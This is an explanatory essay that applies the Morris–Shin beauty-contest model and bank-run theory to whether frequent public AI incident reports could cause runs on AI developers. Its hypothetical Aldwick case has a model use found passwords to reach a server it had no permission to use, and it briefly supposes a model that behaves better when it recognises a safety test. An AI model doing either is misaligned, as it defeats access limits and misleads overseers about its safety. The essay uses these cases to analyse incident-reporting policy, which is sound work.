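# Would frequent public incident reports cause runs on AI developers? The Morris–Shin argument applied to frontier AI safety reporting

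## What a run is, and why public reports might cause one

A run is a rush to withdraw from an organisation, or to leave it, in which each person has more reason to go as others go. In a bank run, for example, depositors take their money out because they expect the bank to fail, and the withdrawals can make it fail. Economists have studied runs mostly in finance. The question here is whether frequent public reports of safety incidents could cause a run on a frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Customers, lenders and staff would take the place of the depositors.

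The worry that public incident reports could cause a run comes from economic theory. In *Social Value of Public Information* (2002), the economists Morris and Shin showed that people who want to act as others do give public news more weight than its accuracy deserves, and that more accurate public news can then leave them worse off. They had in mind central banks, whose remarks can move whole markets. The same reasoning might seem to apply to frontier AI developers, now that laws such as California's SB 53 require them to report serious incidents. Nobody has yet observed a mandatory report causing a run on an AI developer. The case for expecting one rests on proofs about models, measurements from finance, and inferences from both to AI, and the inferences are the weakest part.

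A hypothetical AI developer, Aldwick, has filed an incident report. During a coding task inside the company, one of its models found some passwords, used them to access a server it had no permission to use, and continued for two days before an engineer noticed. Aldwick wrote the report quickly, so the report describes the events but doesn't identify the cause. Perhaps someone set the server up badly, or perhaps the model has learned to get around restrictions and will do so again when customers use it.

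A company that sells scheduling software to hospitals has built its product on Aldwick's model but could switch to a rival's in about a month. A bank's loan to Aldwick comes up for renewal in six weeks. A researcher on Aldwick's safety team has a job offer from another laboratory. Each knows something the others don't. The software company has tested the model since the spring, the bank has seen the accounts, and the researcher knows how good the monitoring is. Each also has reason to wonder what the others will do, because Aldwick uses customers' payments to service the loan, it may stop maintaining the model if it runs short of cash, and the researcher's shares will be worth little if customers and lenders leave.

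Real developers have large financial commitments. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a prospectus in October 2026 ahead of its first sale of shares to the public. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and its money on hand at $131 billion, so it needs future revenue or new funding to meet them. The same article reports that Anthropic took in more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. Aldwick is smaller and closer to running out of money. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay or forgo buying its products. The warning isn't about incident reports, but it shows that a developer considered the loss of customers a risk worth disclosing.

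### A bank with a hundred depositors

*Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) gives the standard account of how a run can bring down a sound organisation. We can describe a simplified version of its bank with only a few numbers.

Suppose a hundred depositors each put 1 into a bank, which uses the money to make a hundred long-term loans of 1 each. The loans will bring in 120 in total if the bank holds them to maturity, but only 80 in a rushed sale today. Any depositor may ask for 1 back today, and the bank pays in order of arrival until it has nothing left. Depositors who wait share whatever remains when the loans mature.

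If everyone waits, each gets 1.20. Suppose instead that L depositors leave today. The bank must raise L in cash, and since each loan sells for 0.80 it has to sell 1.25L of them. That leaves 100 − 1.25L loans, which pay 1.20 each at maturity, for 100 − L depositors to share:

payoff from staying = (120 − 1.5L) / (100 − L)

| Depositors who leave today | Left for the others at maturity | Each depositor who stayed gets |
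|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 1.20 |
| 20 | 90 | 1.13 |
| 40 | 60 | 1.00 |
| 60 | 30 | 0.75 |
| 80 | 0 | 0 |

Leaving pays 1 to those who get to the counter in time, so the tipping point is 40. A depositor should stay if they expect fewer than 40 people to leave, and go if they expect more. If all 100 go, the bank raises 80, pays the first 80 people in the queue in full, and has nothing for the last 20. Money and Banking's *Bank Runs and Panics* calls this a first-mover advantage.

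Both outcomes are what economists call equilibria, because no depositor gains by leaving when everyone else stays, or by staying when everyone else leaves. The bank holds the same loans in either case, but the run destroys 40 units of wealth that would have survived if depositors had waited. Diamond and Dybvig stress that this damage is real, because borrowers lose their loans and have to abandon productive projects. Even a depositor who knows the loans are good should withdraw if they expect a run, so a run doesn't require anyone to be foolish.

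The bank is vulnerable to a run because it owes 100 on demand against assets that would fetch 80. If it had promised only 0.80 to each depositor who left early, those who stayed would get 1.20 however many left, and nobody would need to hurry. Banks promise more than that because depositors value ready cash. *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond 2007) gives a numerical example in which 25 of 100 depositors will need their money early, and nobody knows in advance which 25. The depositors could hold an asset that pays 1 early or 2 late, but they prefer a bank that pays 1.28 early or 1.813 late, even though this exposes them to runs. A depositor at this bank does better by withdrawing early if they expect more than about 56 per cent of the others to do so.

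Some runs are justified. Diamond and Dybvig contrast their account with an older one, from the economist Irving Fisher in 1911, in which depositors run because the bank's assets no longer cover its debts. The two kinds of run differ in the fundamentals, meaning the organisation's true condition, denoted θ in the models. A panic run is a run on an organisation that would have survived had people stayed. If Aldwick's model is dangerous and its managers cannot fix it, customers who leave after reading the report are right to leave, and the report has served its purpose. The objection to public reporting concerns panic runs, where Aldwick would otherwise have survived.

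### What sets a run off

The arithmetic above doesn't determine which of the two outcomes will occur. Diamond and Dybvig suggest that depositors may decide whether to run based on something they can all observe, such as a bad earnings report, a run at another bank, a gloomy government forecast, or even sunspots, if depositors believe they matter.

Moving calm depositors past the tipping point takes a large change in expectations, so, as Diamond explains, the trigger has to be something that nearly every depositor sees and believes the others see. His example is a newspaper story that the bank is performing poorly. The story can start a run even if many readers know it is wrong, because they can't count on the others knowing. He also thinks it sensible for a bank to have a large lobby, because passers-by who see a queue in the street may conclude that a run is under way.

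Public news explains when depositors ran on Northern Rock, a British mortgage bank, but does little to explain why the bank failed. On the evening of 13 September 2007, the BBC reported that the bank had asked the Bank of England for support. The Bank of England announced the next morning that it would provide it. Depositors began to queue outside the branches only after that announcement, according to *Reflections on Northern Rock* (Shin, 2009). But Shin, who wrote the 2002 paper with Morris, points out that the worst had already happened. Ordinary depositors supplied only 23 per cent of the bank's funding that summer. Professional lenders supplied much of the rest, and they stopped renewing their loans when credit markets froze in August, out of public view. The bank's managers had told their regulator about the problem a month before the public heard of it.

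### Signals, and the pull of other people

Morris and Shin define a public signal as news that everyone sees, that everyone knows everyone sees, and so on without end. Such news is common knowledge. Aldwick's incident report becomes a public signal once it is on the front pages. The same text would not be a public signal if it were sent to each customer in a separate letter, with no hint that others had received one. They define a private signal as information that one person has and others do not, such as the software company's own test results.

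Signals also differ in how far they can be trusted. Suppose that Aldwick's true condition θ is a score, with higher meaning sounder, and that the incident report points to a score of 40. Hasty reports are rough, so let the error have a standard deviation of 15 points, which is a variance of 225. The software company's months of testing point to 60, with a standard deviation of 5 and so a variance of 25. Precision is one divided by the variance. The models write it α for the public signal and β for each private one, so here α = 1/225 and β = 1/25, and the private signal is nine times as precise. If the two errors are unrelated, a reader who cared only about the truth would weight the signals by their precision:

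best estimate of θ = (α × 40 + β × 60) / (α + β) = 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 60 = 58

A reader who also wants to do what others do will settle on a number below 58, closer to the report. Morris and Shin prove that this overweighting of the report follows from ordinary rational calculation.

Choices are strategic complements if they become more attractive as more people make them, and strategic substitutes if they become less attractive. Withdrawals from the little bank are complements because each one lowers what the remaining depositors can expect. Decisions to leave Aldwick might instead be substitutes, because its customers share a limited stock of computers. If half of them leave, the other half may get faster answers and a better price, which gives them a reason to stay.

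### The argument in five premises

The case against frequent public reporting depends on both a theory of runs and a theory of news. In Diamond and Dybvig's model, the return on the bank's loans is certain, so no report could tell depositors anything new about it. Morris and Shin's 2002 model has public and private signals but no organisation that can collapse. Each person in it picks a point on a scale and is penalised for being far from the truth or from other people's choices. Applying these two models to AI developers requires five premises, each tested in the sections below.

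1. Those who deal with a developer gain from leaving when others leave.
2. They hold dispersed information of their own that is worth using.
3. Mandatory reports reach them as public signals.
4. More frequent reports make the overreaction worse.
5. The departures that result do more harm than the reports do good.

Diamond and Dybvig say the logic of runs extends beyond banks to any firm whose debts fall due faster than it can turn its assets into cash. A lender who expects the other lenders to refuse renewal may do best to refuse too, even if the firm would be solvent had everyone renewed. Aldwick's lender could be in that position. Aldwick's customers and researchers hold no claim that the company must pay on demand, so anyone who applies the argument to them has to show why they would gain by leaving early.

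The premise that people have private information is easy to overlook, because a run can happen without it. In Morris and Shin's model, if the hospital software company knew nothing about Aldwick beyond the incident report, a more precise report would always make people better off. It can do harm only when people have knowledge of their own and neglect it in favour of the report.

A report also has to reach the public to coordinate anyone, and a legal duty to report does not guarantee that. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 9,001 AI incidents, notes that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Those reports become public signals only if someone publishes or leaks them.

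Morris and Shin cite a precedent for publishing less often. Australia switched from monthly to quarterly trade balance figures because officials felt that noise in the monthly figures was making financial markets too volatile. It is not obvious that the same lesson applies to incident reports, which are published when something has gone wrong rather than on a fixed schedule.

The closest debate in finance about weighing the harm of disclosure against the good concerns stress tests, in which regulators estimate whether banks could withstand a severe downturn. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, describes work by the finance scholars Itay Goldstein and Haresh Sapra on whether to publish the results. Publication disciplines the banks, but it could also start a run, since people who think a bank is sound may still leave it because of what others may think.

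There is evidence for the benefits of incident reports. *Whose Risks Count?* cites two cases. American mines had fewer injuries once their operators had to include safety records in their filings for investors. And when an independent audit published how unevenly some AI systems made errors, the companies that made them reduced the disparities. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) observed that the harms of sharing an incident, such as bad publicity, fall on the organisation that shares it, while the benefits spread to everyone who learns from it. Aldwick's lost revenue is therefore a poor measure of the harm to society. If the software company moves to a rival whose model is just as good, the main loss to society is the month of work it takes to switch.

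## The Morris–Shin model: why public signals get too much weight

In 1936 John Maynard Keynes compared professional investment to a newspaper competition in which readers pick the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs. The prize goes to the reader whose picks come closest to the average choice of all the competitors. Readers' own taste is therefore of little use to them, and they have to predict what the others will pick, knowing that the others are doing the same. Economists now call games of this kind "beauty contests". Morris and Shin's 2002 model is a beauty contest in which people also want to judge some fact about the world correctly.

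### The game

A large number of people each choose a number. For Aldwick, suppose the number is how much of its AI work a customer leaves with the company, on the same 0-to-100 scale as Aldwick's true condition θ. A customer who knew that θ was 70, and who cared about nothing else, would choose 70. Person i chooses a_i and receives

u_i = −(1 − r)(a_i − θ)² − r(L_i − L̄)

The first part penalizes choices that are far from the truth. In the second part, L_i is the average squared distance between person i's choice and everyone else's, and L̄ is the average of L_i over the whole population. A person therefore loses when their choice is further from other people's choices than is typical. The coordination weight r lies between 0 and 1. At r = 0 people care only about the truth, and as r approaches 1 they care almost entirely about matching each other.

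Subtracting L̄ makes the coordination part a zero-sum contest, because whatever one person gains by standing closer to the crowd, others lose. Over the whole population the coordination terms add up to nothing. Morris and Shin therefore measure social welfare by the average squared distance from the truth alone:

W = −(average of (a_i − θ)²)

The result depends heavily on this choice of welfare measure. Murayama (2025), in *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information*, attributes the harm from public news in the 2002 model to a planner who cares only about closeness to θ, while the people in the model also care about matching each other's actions. Woodford (2009), in his *Comment on "Interest Rate Signals and Central Bank Transparency"*, recalls his earlier objection that the measure is unlikely to match what those people want. The result can reverse if agreement is worth something to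 society.

The public signal is y = θ + η, with precision α, and person i's private signal is x_i = θ + ε_i, with precision β. The errors η and ε_i are all independent and normally distributed with mean zero. Before the signals arrive, people regard every value of θ as equally likely.

### Solving for what people choose

Nobody is big enough to move the average, so person i takes the others' choices as given and picks the a_i that gives the highest expected payoff. Setting the derivative of that payoff to zero gives

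(1 − r)(a_i − E_i(θ)) + r(a_i − E_i(ā)) = 0

where ā is the average choice and E_i means person i's expectation given both signals. Rearranged, this is the best reply:

a_i = (1 − r)E_i(θ) + rE_i(ā)

Each person chooses a blend of what they think is true and what they think others will do on average. To find the equilibrium, suppose that everyone else puts some weight κ on their private signal and the remaining 1 − κ on the public one, so that a_j = κx_j + (1 − κ)y. Across a large population the private errors cancel, and the average private signal is simply θ. The error in y doesn't cancel, because everyone has the same one. The average choice is therefore

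ā = κθ + (1 − κ)y

Putting this into the best reply gives

a_i = (1 − r + rκ)E_i(θ) + r(1 − κ)y

Person i's estimate of θ is the precision-weighted one from the earlier example, E_i(θ) = (αy + βx_i)/(α + β). The total weight that person i puts on their own signal is then β(1 − r + rκ)/(α + β). In equilibrium person i behaves like everyone else, so this has to equal κ:

κ = β(1 − r + rκ)/(α + β), which gives κ = β(1 − r)/[α + β(1 − r)]

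The equilibrium choice follows:

a_i = [αy + β(1 − r)x_i] / [α + β(1 − r)]

Morris and Shin also prove that the game has no other equilibrium, so the result does not depend on people happening to settle on one of several outcomes, as depositors do in a bank run.

The formula differs from the best estimate of θ only in the factor (1 − r) next to β, so people use their own information as if it were less precise than it is. With r = 0.75, the software company treats its tests as only 2.25 times as precise as the incident report, instead of nine times, and the report's weight rises from 0.10 to 0.31. If the report is 40 and the tests are 60, the company's best estimate of θ is still 58, but it chooses about 54.

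### Guesses about guesses

Suppose the software company has to guess what Aldwick's other customers think, on average, about Aldwick. The others have read the same report, which gives a figure of 40. They also have test results that the company hasn't seen, and its best guess at the average of those results is its own estimate of θ, 58. The others weight the two sources as the company does, so its guess at their average opinion is 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 58 = 56.2. By the same arithmetic, it expects the others' guesses at the average opinion to average 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 56.2, or about 54.6. If the company repeats this step, the answer is about 46 ten rounds beyond its own estimate and about 42 after twenty.

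If μ stands for β/(α + β), the share of weight that an honest estimate gives to private information, then person i's expectation after k further rounds is

(1 − μ^(k+1))y + μ^(k+1)x_i

Since μ is less than 1, its powers shrink towards zero and the guesses converge on the public signal. Allen, Morris and Shin (2006), in *Beauty Contests and Iterated Expectations in Asset Markets*, describe the case in which the public and private signals are equally precise. A person estimating θ gives each signal half the weight. When estimating the average opinion of θ, the same person gives the public signal three quarters of the weight, and when estimating the average of those estimates, seven eighths.

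People's choices depend on these guesses because each person's best choice depends on the average choice, which in turn depends on everyone else's best choice. Substituting repeatedly turns person i's choice into a weighted average of all the rounds, with weight (1 − r) on their own estimate of θ, (1 − r)r on their guess at the average opinion, (1 − r)r² on the next round, and so on. For the software company with r = 0.75, the sum is 0.25 × 58 + 0.19 × 56.2 + 0.14 × 54.6 + …, which again comes to about 54. A larger r shifts weight to the later rounds, which consist mostly of the public signal.

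A single person's beliefs don't drift in this way. If I expect 58, my forecast today of what I will expect tomorrow is also 58. Statisticians call this the law of iterated expectations. Average opinion doesn't obey it when members of the group know different things. Morris and Shin point out that if it did, every round would give 58, and each person would choose their honest estimate, which is also the best choice for society.

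The convergence doesn't depend on normal distributions either. Allen and colleagues cite a general theorem by Dov Samet, which requires only that people start from the same prior beliefs. Repeated guesses about average guesses then converge to what the public information alone would imply. The convergence can be less regular than in the example, since for some distributions the guess at average opinion is no closer to the public signal than average opinion itself.

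Allen and colleagues also show that this can happen even when people don't want to match each other. They model traders who buy an asset when young and have to sell it to the next generation. Each trader cares only about tomorrow's price, which depends on what tomorrow's buyers will think about the price after that. Prices are biased towards public information, and they respond to changes in the asset's real value more slowly than the traders' own estimates do. A lender that plans to sell Aldwick's loan within the year is in much the same position, even if it has no interest in doing what other lenders do.

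### When more accurate news leaves people worse off

People give the public signal too much weight whenever r is above 0 and they have private information to neglect, but making the signal more precise lowers welfare only for some parameter values.

In equilibrium, person i misses the truth by

a_i − θ = [αη + β(1 − r)ε_i] / [α + β(1 − r)]

The average value of η² is 1/α and that of ε_i² is 1/β, and the two errors are independent, so squaring and averaging gives expected welfare:

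E(W) = −[α + β(1 − r)²] / [α + β(1 − r)]²

How this changes with the precision of the public signal depends on its derivative with respect to α:

[α − (2r − 1)(1 − r)β] / [α + β(1 − r)]³

The denominator is always positive. A slightly more precise public signal therefore lowers welfare exactly when

α/β < (2r − 1)(1 − r)

If r is one half or less, the right-hand side is zero or negative and the condition can't hold. If β is zero, welfare is −1/α, which improves as α rises. More precise public information does harm only if people care more about matching each other than about matching the truth, and the public signal is much less precise than their private information.

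The table uses r = 0.75 and β = 16, so a typical private error is 1/√16 = 0.25 points. It shows what happens as the public signal's precision rises from zero to that of a private signal. The last column gives welfare if everyone used honest weights instead.

| Public precision α | Weight people give the public signal | Weight its accuracy justifies | Expected welfare | Welfare with honest weights |
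|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no public signal) | 0 | 0 | −0.0625 | −0.0625 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.06 | −0.080 | −0.059 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.11 | −0.083 | −0.056 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.078 | −0.050 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 0.33 | −0.0625 | −0.042 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.50 | −0.0425 | −0.031 |

At α = 1, the public signal is typically off by one point, four times as much as a private signal. Its accuracy justifies a weight of 0.06, but people give it 0.20. Because they rely less on their own signals, the loss from private errors falls from 0.0625 to 0.04. But the public error adds 0.04, so people end up further from the truth than if nothing had been published. Welfare is lowest at α = 2 and doesn't return to its starting level until α = 8.

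If people weighted the signals correctly, every improvement in the public signal would help, so all of the harm in this example comes from overweighting. Even so, an overweighted signal often does no harm overall. At α = 16, people give the public signal a weight of 0.80 when 0.50 would be right, and they are still much better off than without it. Aldwick's customers also benefit from the incident report if they care a little less about what the others do. With r = 0.5, they give the report a weight of 0.18 when 0.10 would be right, and their average squared error still falls from 25 to about 24. With r = 0.75, it rises to about 33.

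Welfare falls and then rises as the public signal becomes more precise, so intermediate precision is the worst option in the harmful range. Morris and Shin conclude that a publisher who can reach only a limited precision should release either everything it can or nothing. In the table, a publisher that can't get beyond α = 4 would do best to release nothing, and one that can reach α = 16 should publish at that precision. Better private information raises welfare in this model whatever the values of r and α. Helping Aldwick's customers test its model more thoroughly would therefore raise welfare in every case, though it would also raise the precision a public report needs to be beneficial.

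More reliable public news does harm under narrower conditions when the question has a yes-or-no answer. Morris and Shin's *Web Appendix for "Social Value of Public Information"* (2002) works through a two-person version in which θ is either 0 or 1, each with probability one half. In that version, better public news can do harm only if r is above one half and each private signal is right at least 97 per cent of the time. The harm is also small. With r = 0.75 and private signals that are right 98 per cent of the time, improving the public signal from a coin toss to 78 per cent accuracy raises the expected squared error from 0.0280 to 0.0284, and further improvement reduces it. If customers need to know whether Aldwick's model is safe to use, very few of them could claim to be 97 per cent reliable before they read the report.

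### Svensson's objection

Newspapers and central bankers took the 2002 paper as a warning against saying too much. *The Economist* titled its article "It's not always good to talk". Lars Svensson thought they had misread the paper. In *Morris and Shin (2002) Is Actually Pro Transparency, Not Con* (Svensson, 2006), he accepts the model and its formulas, and asks which values of α, β and r are plausible.

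The expression (2r − 1)(1 − r) has a maximum of one eighth, at r = 0.75. So however much people care about matching one another, a more precise public signal lowers welfare only if it starts out less than one eighth as precise as a single person's private signal. At any other r, the public signal has to be even less precise. Svensson finds this extremely unlikely for a central bank, which spends far more on collecting and analysing economic data than any private firm does. He cites research by Christina and David Romer showing that the Federal Reserve's forecasts were more accurate than private ones. He also complains that the graph in the 2002 paper makes the harmful region look too large by drawing its border with too gentle a slope.

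Svensson then considers the choice between publishing and saying nothing. Without a public signal, expected welfare is −1/β. Setting the welfare formula equal to this gives the precision at which publishing breaks even:

α = β(2r − 1)

Since r is less than 1, this is less than β. A public signal at least as precise as a private one is therefore better than no public signal, however much people care about matching each other's actions.

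| Coordination weight r | A little more precision does harm if α/β is below | Publishing is worse than silence if α/β is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | never | never |
| 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

The first column shows when making a report slightly more precise does harm, and the second shows when publishing it is worse than complete silence. The one-eighth rule applies only to the first. Aldwick's incident report is one ninth as precise as the customers' tests, so making it slightly more precise would do harm only if r lay between about 0.67 and 0.83. Publishing it at all would be worse than silence for any r above about 0.56. A law that requires reports is a choice between publishing and silence, so applying the one-eighth rule to it makes the model sound more reassuring about such a law than it is.

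But complete silence isn't possible. Svensson observes that there is always some public information about the economy, and the same is true of AI developers, whose models people discuss in newspapers and compare in published tests. If what everyone already knows is at least one eighth as precise as a private signal, any further public information raises welfare, whatever the value of r. This standard isn't demanding, since for Aldwick it would mean shared knowledge with a typical error of about 14 points or less, compared with 5 points for a customer's own tests.

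Whether Svensson's comparison with central banks carries over depends on what θ is. The hospital software company has tested Aldwick's model for months on its own scheduling tasks, and it may well know more about how well the model performs them than Aldwick could put into a hurried report. But it knows almost nothing about why the model used the passwords or whether Aldwick's engineers have fixed the problem. Woodford makes a similar distinction for central banks. Outsiders have their own information about the economy, but a central bank knows far more than they do about how it makes its decisions, so there is little risk that explaining those decisions will crowd out better information held by outsiders. By the same reasoning, the Morris–Shin model gives a developer little reason to keep quiet about the cause of an incident and the repair, and more reason to be careful with a general verdict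 on how safe its AI model is.

### The reply

Morris, Shin and the economist Hui Tong replied in the same issue of the *American Economic Review*, writing, "We accept the conclusions in Svensson (2006)." They added that the hurdle β(2r − 1) can be quite high when r is close to 1, as the last rows of the table show. Whether a particular public signal clears it is therefore an empirical question, and the answer varies by setting. For Aldwick with r = 0.75, a report would need a typical error below about 7 points to do better than silence, and the hurried report's typical error is 15. With r = 0.95, a report would need to be almost as accurate as the customers' tests.

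Their main response was to drop the assumption that everyone's errors are independent. People often share a mistaken belief, and the public authority may share it too. In their example two people have private signals

x_i = θ + ½z + ½ε_i

where z is an error common to both of them, such as a flaw in the conventional wisdom. The central bank can observe one signal that contains the same flaw, θ + ωz, and another that doesn't, θ + ε_c. All the error terms are independent with variance 1, and r is one half, where more public precision could never do harm in the original model. The bank can either combine its two signals into the most accurate estimate available, or ignore the first and publish only the second.

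With ω = 1, the combined estimate has an error variance of one half, while the independent signal has an error variance of 1. The combined estimate is twice as precise but produces lower welfare, −0.389 against −0.347, because it repeats an error already in people's private signals, while the independent signal gives them new information. When people then rely on the public signal to coordinate, the combined estimate misleads both of them in the same direction.

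This restores the possibility that a more precise public signal does harm, and under milder conditions than in 2002. But publishing nothing would be worse than either policy, because each person would have only their own signal, with an error variance of one half, and welfare would be −0.5. The result depends on ω. Svensson argues that ω = ½ is the natural value, because a central bank that collected and averaged private opinions would pick up the common flaw only as strongly as private people do. At that value, the combined estimate gives welfare of −0.2 and is clearly the better choice. The two policies give equal welfare when ω is about 0.8.

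Errors of this kind are easy to imagine in AI. Suppose Aldwick's customers all rely on the same published safety test, and the model behaves better whenever it recognises the test. If Aldwick also bases its incident report on that test, the report will seem to independently confirm what the customers already believe, when it only repeats the same mistake. An engineer's account of the server logs might be more useful to them, even if it is a much rougher guide to the model's overall safety.

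Morris, Shin and Tong raise a related problem for the publisher. A central bank watches markets to learn about the economy, but the more its own statements have shaped market opinion, the more the markets just repeat what it has said. A regulator would make this mistake if it published Aldwick's report and then treated the loss of customers as evidence about Aldwick's safety.

Private signals also work more like public ones when people share the same errors. The web appendix gives a formula for private signals whose errors have a correlation of ρ between any two people. In the equilibrium choice, the factor (1 − r) that shrinks β becomes (1 − r)/(1 − rρ). With r = 0.75 and no correlation, people treat their own signal as if it had a quarter of its true precision. With a correlation of 0.8, they treat it as if it had 62.5 per cent. As the correlation approaches 1, the shrinking disappears,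 because a signal whose errors everyone shares is almost as good for coordination as a public one. Customers who all use the same testing firm would therefore underweight their results less than customers who each run their own tests.

### When people have to pay for what they know

So far we have assumed that people get their private signals for free. In practice, the software company pays engineers to test Aldwick's model and could stop. Morris and Shin suggest that this choice could make matters worse, since people who give their own information too little weight also have less reason to pay for it.

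Later work confirms that better public information reduces private research, but the effect on welfare is ambiguous. *Optimal and Robust Disclosure of Public Information* (Ui, 2022) models a game in three stages. A policymaker chooses how precise the public signal will be, each person decides how precise a private signal to buy, and then everyone sees their signals and acts. When the public signal is more precise, people buy less precise private signals. They know less as a result but also save money, and either effect can be larger, so welfare can rise or fall.

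In the beauty contest, more public precision can still lower welfare for some research costs. Ui therefore considers a policymaker who doesn't know what research costs people and judges each level of precision by the worst result that any plausible cost could produce. More public precision is always better by that standard, and Ui offers this as a new argument for openness at central banks. But *Impacts of Public Information on Flexible Information Acquisition* (2022) finds that when people can acquire information flexibly, more precise public news can reduce welfare even with r below one half, where the 2002 model rules out harm. The effect on Aldwick's customers would depend heavily on whether they kept testing the model themselves once incident reports became regular.

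## How the result changes with payoffs and with how people reason

In the 2002 model, matching other people is a zero-sum contest, so any accuracy that people sacrifice to match is wasted. This is a good description of traders who try to guess what other traders will pay for Aldwick's loan, since they win at each other's expense. It is a poor description of several software companies that rely on Aldwick's model to about the same extent, because their products may work together more smoothly and their engineers can share fixes, which benefits all of them.

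### When agreement is worth something

Angeletos and Pavan (2006), in *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information*, give a general test that covers both situations. It compares the coordination weight r that people actually have with the weight r* that would be best for everyone. To find r*, they imagine a planner who can change people's incentives but can't pool their information. The planner has to trade off two kinds of error. An error in the public signal moves everyone in the same direction, while errors in private signals scatter people around the average. The best coordination weight depends on which does more damage:

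r* = 1 − (cost to society of a shared error) / (cost to society of a private error of the same size)

In the 2002 model, society's loss depends only on how far actions are from the truth, so shared and private errors add equally to it and r* is zero. Any desire to match others is therefore stronger than is socially optimal. Now suppose that each person loses (1 − r)(a_i − θ)² + r(a_i − ā)², and that society's loss is the average of these. A private error still adds 1 per unit of squared error, but a shared error adds only 1 − r, because people who make the same error still match each other. So r* equals r, and people give the public signal the weight a planner would choose, even though its accuracy alone would justify less.

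The table applies this to Aldwick's customers, with r = 0.75 and the same incident report and tests as before. The rows differ only in the way of counting society's loss. In every row, customers make the same choices and give the report a weight of 0.31.

| What counts as a loss to society | r* | Loss without the report | Loss with the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the truth only (the 2002 model) | 0 | 25 | 33 |
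| Distance from the truth and from the average choice | 0.75 | 25 | 17 |
| Distance from the truth and from each other person's choice | 0.86 | 44 | 26 |

The last row is Woodford's variant, which drops the L̄ term from the 2002 payoff. In this variant, customers pay too little attention to the report because each ignores how their own private errors make it harder for others to match them.

Suppose that people who knew θ exactly would choose what is best for society. Angeletos and Pavan prove that more precise public information then always raises welfare if r is at least zero and no greater than r*. It can lower welfare only if r exceeds r*, and even then it doesn't always do so.

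Several economic models pass this test. In a 2005 model by Christian Hellwig, which Angeletos and Pavan discuss, firms set prices and each wants to stay close to its competitors. Scattered prices hurt consumers in that model, so r* is greater than r and public information always helps. In another example, the return on an investment rises with the total that everyone invests. Investors consider their own return but not the benefit to others, and r* is twice r. Aldwick's customers may resemble these investors, since each customer's payments help maintain the model that the others use. A lender who hurries to be repaid before other lenders is closer to the 2002 model, because part of its gain comes at the other lenders' expense.

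The proviso about knowing θ matters too. Angeletos and Pavan show that if more than half of a component of an investment's return comes at other people's expense, better information about that component, public or private, lowers welfare because it helps people pursue the wrong goal more accurately. Angeletos, Iovino and La'O (2011), in *Cycles, Gaps, and the Social Value of Information*, find the same division in a model of the whole economy. Better information helps if changes in technology and tastes drive booms and recessions, but it can hurt if changes in monopoly power do. Using estimates for the United States, they find that it helps. An incident report could lower welfare in the same way if it showed customers how to profit from a model that gets around other companies' access controls.

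### When people would rather differ

With strategic substitutes, r is negative. The 2002 formula still gives people's choices, but the factor (1 − r) is greater than 1, so people weight their private information as if it were more precise than it is. Angeletos and Pavan explain that a public signal is a good guide to what others will do, so people who want to act differently from others rely on it less.

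Suppose r = −0.5 for Aldwick's customers, because they compete for its limited stock of computers. The software company then gives the report a weight of 0.07 instead of the 0.10 that accuracy justifies, and it chooses 58.6 instead of 58. The difference is small, but it goes in the opposite direction from a run.

Whether people underweight public information too much again depends on r*. In one of Angeletos and Pavan's examples, many small producers decide how much to make before they know what demand will be. Each wants to produce less if others produce more, because the price will be lower. Here r* equals r, so private and public information both raise welfare, though private information helps more than public information of the same precision. But if firms compete by choosing quantities and we care only about their total profits, more public information isn't guaranteed to help.

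### When some people matter more than others

In the models so far, each person wants to match everyone else equally. Murayama lets each person care about matching particular people, and finds that public information can then lower welfare even when the measure of welfare includes everything that individuals care about.

In his example, Bob and Carol want to match each other. Ann wants to match Bob, but neither Bob nor Carol tries to match her. Bob and Carol could be two large cloud companies that resell Aldwick's model, and Ann could be the hospital software company. Suppose the resellers put a weight of 0.95 on matching each other and 0.05 on the truth, while Ann puts 0.2 on matching Bob and 0.8 on the truth. The report is still one ninth as precise as each company's own tests.

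How much each of them relies on the report is proportional to their Katz–Bonacich centrality, which adds up a person's ties, the ties of the people they are tied to, and so on, with a discount at each step. The two resellers give the report a weight of 0.69, and Ann gives it 0.22. Because the report is so rough, the resellers' typical distance from the truth rises from 5 points to more than 10. But each reseller's expected loss falls from 49 to 10, because they now agree with each other. Ann's expected loss rises from 30 to 34. She has learned something about Aldwick, but Bob has moved so far from the truth that she can't stay close to both him and the truth.

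This happens only under rather special conditions. Private signals must be more than about four times as precise as the public one, the resellers must care a great deal about each other, and Ann must care about Bob a little but not too much. If she cared about him more, she would gain from the report because it helps her predict what he will do. Total welfare falls only if the losses of people like Ann outweigh the resellers' gains. With these numbers, that would take eighteen people like her, but one can be enough if the report is much less precise, the resellers care almost entirely about each other, and she cares more about Bob than she does here. If everyone has equally strong ties, publishing the report never does harm in this model, and it helps more as those ties get stronger.

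The pattern might still be realistic for AI, since many small companies buy access to models through a few large companies. Murayama adds that someone on the edge of such a network may withhold their findings to keep the centre from overreacting, even if publishing would be better for the group. A small customer that discovered a flaw in Aldwick's model could be in this position.

### What people do in the laboratory

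All of these results assume that people work out the equilibrium. *Measuring Agents' Reaction to Private and Public Information* (Cornand and Heinemann, 2010) tested whether they do, using 288 participants in Strasbourg, most of them students. In each round a computer paired people at random and drew a hidden number between 50 and 450 for each pair. Each person saw two hints, one private and one that their partner could also see. Both hints were equally accurate, each off by at most 10 in either direction, so someone who cared only about the hidden number should have averaged them.

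The experimenters varied r by changing the payment. With r = 0.5, a player earned 200 points, minus the squared distance between their choice and their partner's, minus the squared distance between their choice and the hidden number. With r = 0 only the hidden number mattered, and with r = 1 only the partner's choice did. Players did not compete to be closer to the crowd than other people. Such a contest would have made the task harder to follow without changing the equilibrium choice.

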